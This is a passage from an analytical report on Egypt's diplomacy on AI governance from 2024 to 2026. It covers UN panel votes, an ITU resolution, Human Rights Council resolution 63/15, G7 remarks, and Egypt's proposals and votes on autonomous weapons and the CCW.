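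On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's members. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed the 40 experts for three years by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

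Egypt did not vote against the appointments or abstain. It probably voted in favour, since the G77 supported them, but the UN's summary does not name the 117 members that voted yes, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. In a statement published by the Group of 77 (2026), Uruguay, speaking for the group, welcomed the Secretary-General's list and said that the selection should be transparent and merit-based, with regional and academic diversity. It also regretted the call for a vote.

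The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. The themes the United Nations proposed included the social and economic effects of AI, help for countries that lack skills and computing power, and safety. No separate Egyptian statement at the meeting is known, so the G77's position is again the best guide to what Egypt supported.

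EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found that the G77 statement did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in human rights law. The analysis concluded that governments disagree about a rights-based approach, but that access to technology was a common theme and the one most likely to lead to commitments. Egypt can hardly object to that emphasis, since it sponsored the 2024 resolution on the same subject. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

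### The telecommunication resolution of 2025

At the 2025 World Telecommunication Development Conference in Azerbaijan, MCIT proposed Egypt's own draft resolution on AI technologies in telecommunication development. Members of the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, hold the conference every few years to set the programme of its Development Sector, which helps poorer countries build networks and skills.

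The resolution directs the Development Sector to provide technical assistance and training in information and communication technologies, especially to developing countries, according to iAfrica. The sector already did such work, so the attention to AI is presumably new. The published accounts mention no budget or targets.

Negotiations took more than ten days and 12 formal sessions. Some regional groups and individual countries had concerns about the draft, and the Egyptian delegation answered them with "clarifications" that helped secure a consensus. The concerns have not been made public, and it is not publicly known whether Egypt changed the text to address them. Egypt also led talks that made AI a core topic for the ITU's Study Group 2, which works on digital transformation. Egypt is due to chair the group from 2026 to 2029.

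iAfrica and MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* both describe the outcome as a "binding recommendation". The label is close to a contradiction in terms, and as applied to governments it is wrong. States bind themselves in the ITU through its Constitution, its Convention and its regulations on radio and international telecommunications, which are treaties. A development conference cannot add to these by passing a resolution. What it can do is instruct the ITU's own staff, and in that narrow sense the Development Sector does have to act on Egypt's text. The two articles share so much wording that they probably rest on the same Egyptian press release, which may be where the phrase began.

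Still, this is good evidence of Egyptian initiative. Egypt chose the subject, wrote the draft and defended it, and will hold a chair that lets it follow up. But the resolution covers only what one UN agency offers to countries that ask for help, and does not address how anyone builds or uses AI.

### The Human Rights Council resolution of 2026

The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states in Geneva, opened a session on 7 September 2026. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called at the opening for "red lines" for AI and independent checks of its safety, and that several countries were bringing competing proposals. On 6 October the Council adopted resolution 63/15, on the implications of AI for human rights, without a vote.

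The law professor Yuval Shany summarises the text in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. The text has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs. The preamble lists AI's benefits in areas such as health and education, then the rights it can damage, including privacy, freedom of expression and protection from discrimination. The preamble also calls for meaningful human oversight and effective remedies, and for states and companies to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights. The operative part confirms that international law applies to AI. It calls on governments to consider human rights when they write their own rules, and to take appropriate measures against harm.

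Youm7's *مصر تقود مبادرة لاعتماد أول قرار بمجلس حقوق الإنسان حول الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an Egyptian newspaper report, has a different emphasis. It presents the resolution as a reflection of Egypt's own vision and names the right to development, decent work, and cultural and linguistic diversity as priorities. It then lists training, technical help and the transfer of technology on agreed terms, the same formula as in the 2024 resolution. Shany's summary confirms that these subjects are in the text, mentioning labour standards, languages with little digital material, technology transfer and access to open models. But the text also includes a longer list of civil and political rights that the Egyptian report leaves out.

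The follow-up also suits Egypt's priorities. According to Youm7, the resolution requires a Council meeting on human rights and AI, capacity building and the technology gap, followed by a report on the discussion and its results.

#### Who led it

Accounts differ on which country led the initiative. Youm7 names Egypt as the leader in its headline, and describes it as working "in partnership with Bangladesh" and a group of states from several regions. It also says that Egypt's mission in Geneva led intensive consultations on the text. According to Bangladesh's mission in Geneva, as reported by the news site bdnews24 (2026), Bangladesh initiated and led a core group that also included Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal. Bangladesh presented the draft for the group at a preparatory meeting in August.

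The Egyptian and Bangladeshi missions both have an interest in claiming credit for the resolution. The International Commission of Jurists, a legal organisation with no such interest, supports Bangladesh's claim. Its review of the session, *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (Velez, 2026), describes the resolution as led by Bangladesh and other states from the Global South, and does not name Egypt. This description is slightly inaccurate, since the core group also included Austria and Greece. Most likely, Bangladesh was the lead sponsor and Egypt was an active partner that ran some of the consultations.

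Egypt's sponsorship of this resolution is still more significant than its sponsorship of the American-led text in March 2024. By Shany's count, only 13 states co-sponsored this resolution, compared with more than 120 for the American-led one. Egypt was also one of the eight states that put forward the draft.

#### Whether it was the first

The UN Human Rights Council had adopted resolutions on new digital technologies, including AI, in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025, so Youm7's headline calling this one the Council's first resolution on AI is too broad. AFP described the 2023 resolution as the Council's "first look" at the development of AI. That resolution already called for people to be able to get an adequate explanation of decisions made with AI, and it took note of UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics (UN Human Rights Council, 2023).

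The body of the Youm7 article makes the more careful claim that the resolution is the first to treat AI and human rights "in an integrated way". The claim holds up in that form. Shany similarly calls it the first detailed resolution devoted only to the effects of AI systems on human rights.

Other countries wrote most of the earlier texts. The draft of the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* lists Morocco, South Korea, Singapore and many European states as sponsors, but not Egypt. Egypt may have joined later, as it did in the General Assembly in 2024. Even so, its membership in a core group on this subject appears to be recent.

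#### The objection about surveillance

In a joint statement published by the International Service for Human Rights (*HRC63*, 2026), civil society organisations welcomed the resolution's language on economic, social and cultural rights, environmental damage, and the concentration of AI wealth in few hands. They wanted stronger language on groups that already face discrimination. Their main regret was that the text does not sufficiently address surveillance with AI, or its effects on freedom of assembly and association. They argued that governments already use AI for surveillance and control.

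The core group is not known to have replied publicly. It could argue that the resolution covers privacy and a very wide range of other issues, and that a text meant to pass without a vote has to leave out some of what divides governments. But surveillance is an important issue for a resolution on AI and human rights, and privacy does not cover all of it, because people who expect cameras to identify them at a protest may stay at home.

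There is not enough evidence to blame Egypt for the omission. No public record shows who proposed or resisted which words in the negotiations, and the core group had seven other members. The omission is consistent with the Egyptian government's interests, however, since AFTE has warned that the government's plans to gauge public opinion with AI could turn into surveillance.

On 5 October the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on accessibility proposed by China, which covers AI among other technologies. Egypt and Cuba were among those who praised it, and supporters said its provisions on technical assistance met the needs of developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026).

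### What Egypt said at the G7

Egypt does not belong to the G7 group of wealthy democracies, but it took part in two of the group's meetings on AI in 2026. President El-Sisi attended a session on the safe and rapid deployment of AI at the summit in Evian, France, on 17 June. According to Vetogate's headline, he stressed the importance of AI governance. Most of the article, however, relays his spokesman's summary of the general discussion among the leaders and company heads at the session, who said that AI brings opportunities and risks and that each country needs a roadmap and laws for it. The article does not make clear what El-Sisi himself argued for.

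Foreign Minister Abdelatty was more specific at a ministerial meeting in Paris on 9 November. He called for inclusive, balanced international frameworks that let all countries benefit from AI, Vetogate reports. He wanted African and Arab states to help develop and govern the technology according to their own priorities. He also said Egypt had contributed to drafting the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, though some of his colleagues have claimed a larger role for Egypt.

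The most concrete part of the reported speech is Abdelatty's welcome for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The speech contains no proposal for a treaty, a fund or limits on particular uses of AI. The United States, the G7's most powerful member, had voted against the panel's membership nine months earlier and called both bodies an overreach. Egypt has a seat in the Dialogue but only an invitation to the G7, so its preference for the UN bodies is easy to understand. Egypt's vote in February is unconfirmed, so Abdelatty's welcome is also the clearest public sign that the country supports the panel.

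## Egypt's position on military AI and autonomous weapons

Egypt wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, although the texts it has backed on civilian AI are all non-binding. Its most detailed known statement on any AI subject, *Views on opportunities and challenges of application of artificial intelligence*, sets out this position. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, on 24 December 2024, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Governments then sent in their views, which the Secretary-General summarised in June 2025 in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. Egypt probably wrote its *Views* in the first half of that year.

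The resolution mainly concerns military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action. Egypt still raised LAWS near the start of its reply and called them the most pressing threat to peace and security among the military uses of AI.

### A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest

Egypt supports a "two-tiered approach", in which states ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The legally binding ban would apply to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) "that function without human control or oversight" and that no army could use in compliance with international humanitarian law, which, among other things, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. Egypt credits the proposal to the UN Secretary-General. Stop Killer Robots (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, reported that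 he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new international law on them in October 2023, and that he wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026.

It is not clear which weapons Egypt would ban. In one sentence it joins two conditions with "and", so a weapon would be banned only if it lacked human control and could not comply with the law. In the next sentence it asks for a ban on all weapons that function without human control. A government could develop a weapon that runs on its own and argue that it distinguishes soldiers from civilians better than a human soldier does. The first wording might allow that weapon, but the second would ban it. Egypt probably means the second, since it also wants human judgement and control throughout the life of every military AI system.

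Egypt does not oppose military AI as such. It argues that a treaty would help states get the most from new military applications while dealing with their dangers.

### What Egypt would deal with first

Egypt wants states to rank the other military uses of AI by risk, so that talks do not dwell on minor ones. It gives priority to systems that enable the use of force or make it more likely, and it mentions greater autonomy in nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles (very fast missiles that can manoeuvre in flight). It ranks command and control and target selection above logistics planning, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and offensive systems above defensive ones.

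The ban would cover a hypothetical munition that circles over an area, picks out a vehicle and strikes it without anyone approving the attack. If the manufacturer adds an operator who watches a screen and can call off the strike, it is less certain that the ban would apply, because Egypt's wording refers to weapons without human control "or oversight", and watching a screen is arguably oversight.

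Software that proposes targets to an officer is outside the ban as long as the officer decides whether to attack. It would still be among the first systems that Egypt wants to discuss, and Egypt wants people to be able to review such software critically and understand its output. This is difficult when an officer approves hundreds of proposals a day, with a few seconds for each. Egypt recognises a version of this problem, writing that governments claim to keep humans in control as a matter of doctrine, but that some may be tempted to make their weapons more autonomous for military advantage. It does not propose a test, such as a minimum review time, to distinguish real control from a formality.

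A program that plans deliveries of fuel and food would be the lowest priority and take up little of the negotiators' time, though Egypt's general principles, including compliance with international law and human oversight, would still apply to it.

The ranking is sensible for these cases, but the line between reconnaissance and target selection is hard to maintain. A program that recognises vehicles in drone footage does reconnaissance until someone connects it to targeting software, and then its errors become targeting errors. The preference for dealing with offensive systems first has a similar problem, since the same missile can often be used for attack or defence.

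### One UN process, and Egypt's place outside the CCW

Egypt wants governments to discuss military AI in a single UN process open to every state. It warns that competing initiatives would produce fragmented rules, which it says has happened with other new technologies. Companies, researchers and campaigners could give their views, but governments would make the decisions.

The obvious existing forum for discussing LAWS is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular types of weapon. A group of government experts on LAWS has worked under it since 2016, according to the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Egypt complains that the group is not universal, that it has no mandate to cover military AI as a whole, and that its progress "remains quite minimal".

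The complaint about the mandate is the strongest, because a group on LAWS has no obvious authority over areas such as cyber operations or nuclear command. The complaint about membership is also accurate, but Egypt is one of the missing members. It signed the CCW on 10 April 1981, the day the treaty opened for signature, but never ratified it. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties and four states that signed without becoming parties: Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam.

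This limits what Egypt can do there. States outside the treaty count as observers, along with international organisations and civil society groups. The group's Dutch chair held a separate online consultation for observers on 28 January 2026, where some gave feedback on the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Chair of Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons holds informal consultations* (2026). Observers can try to persuade the parties, but the parties decide by consensus, so each of them can block a text. Egypt would gain that power by ratifying. It has given no known public reason for staying out, and its submission does not mention that it is not a party.

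There is also a good argument for the CCW, whose parties include all the major military powers, as the Netherlands points out. A ban on autonomous weapons would achieve little without the states that can build them. Stop Killer Robots (2024) counted 27 submissions to a UN report on LAWS that considered the CCW the preferable or an appropriate forum. Russia complained in 2023 that the General Assembly's first draft resolution on LAWS would undermine work under the treaty (United Nations, 2023). Russia can block a decision in the CCW but not in the Assembly, so it has an interest in keeping the subject in the CCW, while Egypt has an interest in moving it to the Assembly.

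An Assembly process would give every state a seat, but it could not make any of them join the resulting treaty. Egypt, for example, is not a party to the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In October 2008 it objected that states had concluded the cluster munitions treaty "outside the framework of the United Nations", according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. Its preference for the UN is therefore long-standing and not a pretext invented for AI. But Egypt also objected to the content of that treaty, and it abstained every year from 2015 to 2021 on the Assembly resolution promoting it, according to the Monitor.

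Egypt's warning about competing initiatives presumably extends to REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea began outside the UN in 2023. Egypt does not name REAIM in its submission, but writes that it "follows closely" the various international initiatives and wants to bring them under the UN. It has reservations about where the talks take place but does not reject what the summits have produced. It is unconfirmed whether Egypt endorsed any of the summits' documents. Egypt says it also represents North Africa in a smaller forum, the African Union's advisory group on AI, peace and security.

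### Strict limits on weapons, few limits on technology

Egypt wants to keep military AI away from armed groups and other non-state actors while protecting states' right to acquire AI and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. It therefore opposes "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms" and "any type of discriminatory export controls".

Egypt's reason is that developing countries have a right to benefit from the technology. In its submission, it asks for the same kind of training and technology transfer for military AI that it has sought for civilian AI. Without this, a few rich states could keep the most advanced systems and write rules for everyone else. Egypt's long campaign over nuclear weapons in the Middle East probably also influences its position. Each year it asks the Assembly to support a zone free of them, and Israel voted against that text in 2025.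 Because Egypt wants Israel to accept the same nuclear limits as everyone else, it has reason to distrust rules that apply only to some states.

The objection to a ban is that it would be hard to verify. Two identical-looking drones may differ only in whether their software waits for a person to approve each strike. An inspector couldn't detect this by counting drones, and an army could change the setting after the inspector left. Outsiders would need access to software, test records or attack logs, which armies like to keep secret. Export controls are one of the few alternatives, because they limit who can get the chips and components. If Egypt rejects both this access and export controls, the ban it is asking for would depend on trust.

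Egypt could reply that it opposes only "arbitrary" oversight and "discriminatory" controls, and that inspections every party accepted on equal terms would be neither. It could also note that states banned biological weapons in the 1970s without a system of inspections, and that a ban can still make a government reluctant to admit to having a weapon. These are reasonable answers, but Egypt does not define the two adjectives or propose any form of verification it would accept. Without definitions, a government could easily call any inspection it disliked arbitrary. For now, Egypt's support for a ban is clearer than its willingness to let anyone check compliance.

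### How Egypt has voted

The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. It passed its first draft resolution on LAWS in 2023, with 164 states in favour. Egypt's votes on that text and on the LAWS and military AI resolutions of 2024 are unconfirmed. For 2025, however, the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives the votes by country, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* adds the totals in the full Assembly.

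| Resolution in 2025 | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | General Assembly | Egypt's vote in the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAWS | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | In favour |
| Military AI | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | In favour of at least 10 of the 14 paragraphs voted on separately; vote on the whole text unconfirmed |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Unconfirmed |

Egypt's vote on the LAWS resolution matches its stated position. The committee voted separately on 11 paragraphs, and Egypt supported ten, including those on the two-tier approach and on future negotiations. It has no recorded vote on the other, possibly because its delegate missed it. Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution. China and Saudi Arabia were among the states that abstained, so Egypt took a firmer position than the largest Arab economy.

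However, Egypt did not sponsor either the LAWS resolution or the one on military AI in the committee. Austria and ten other countries led on LAWS. The Netherlands and South Korea led on military AI, with sponsors that included Morocco, Tunisia, Kenya and Nigeria. Egypt led on other drafts in the same session: one on a Middle Eastern nuclear-weapon-free zone, one on behalf of the Arab states on nuclear proliferation in the region, and one with Sri Lanka on preventing an arms race in space. It supports a ban on LAWS, but the subject does not seem to be near the top of its disarmament agenda.

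Egypt also explained its votes on military AI and on nuclear command, but not on LAWS. States often use these explanations to record a reservation about a text they support. In a statement from its UN mission in New York, Egypt warned against "any attempt to integrate artificial intelligence applications to managing nuclear weapons" and called for meaningful human control over them. The nuclear resolution, which Mexico introduced, raises similar concerns about reduced human control and accidental use, according to Reaching Critical Will.

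### The Geneva decision of November 2026

One of Egypt's complaints about the CCW is somewhat less justified than it was in 2025. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus, after agreeing on a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript. This was a tangible result, though the group reached it by leaving open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

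The CCW's parties considered the report at a review conference in Geneva that November. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had urged states to support a mandate to negotiate a new protocol on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the group's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Egypt's position would put it among them, but it is unconfirmed whether the count includes Egypt.

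On 21 November the parties agreed to start developing international rules, without deciding whether they would be binding. Most states favoured a binding agreement, but countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, treats the outcome as a postponement, because Russia blocked formal negotiations and the talks will now run until 2028. Both descriptions are fair, since governments have agreed to work on a text but the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a treaty will pass without one.

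Egypt is not known to have commented on the decision, and as an observer it had no power to block it. Egypt got less than it asked for, because the work continues in a forum it considers too narrow and the parties have not promised a binding ban. Egypt could ratify the CCW and gain a say over the text before 2028. It could also press for negotiations in the General Assembly, where 164 states supported the LAWS resolution in 2025. Some of those states, however, would probably not vote to take the subject out of the CCW.
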